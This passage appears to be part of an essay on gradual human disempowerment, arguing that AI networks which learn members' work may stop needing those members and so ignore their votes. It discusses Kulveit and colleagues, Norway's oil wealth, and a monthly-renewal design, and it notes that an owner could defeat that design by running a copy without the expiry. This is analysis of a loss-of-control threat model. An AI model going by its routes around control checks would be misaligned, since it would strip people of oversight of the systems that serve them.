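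The argument applies to a network that learns from its members. As machines on Kaplan's network learned from members' solutions and took over work, the network would need the members less. They might keep their votes, but an owner who no longer needed their work would lose less by ignoring those votes. Institutional alignment doesn't remove this danger, because AI auditors could check one another well without giving anyone a reason to consult people.

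This argument rests on history and incentives. It doesn't measure how likely people are to lose influence or how quickly they would lose it. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)*, a critique of these scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled before machines knew everything people know, institutions would still need people.

Institutions also have reasons other than need to serve people. Many states support pensioners and severely disabled people who do no paid work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these people have relatives and fellow citizens whom the state does need. Norway is a harder case for them because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. It isn't a perfect test, since its government still taxes its citizens, but it suggests that institutions built while people have power can last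 even when the state comes to need those people somewhat less. Ruan likewise argues for designing institutions before a society of agents settles into fixed habits.

Owning the network might also help members, because they would have a legal claim to its income even when it no longer needed their work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay prosperous through capital ownership or government payments but still lose control over what the economy produces. They also note that governments have seized property before. They offer some proposals for slowing this loss of control, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

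Designers could try to create the need on purpose. The network's permission to act might expire every month unless a majority of members renewed it, so an owner who ignored them would lose the service. This would work only if the owner couldn't run a copy without the expiry date. Competitors whose networks didn't need this renewal would also have an advantage, so governments would have to impose the rule on everyone. A government that drew most of its taxes from such networks would have less reason to do so.
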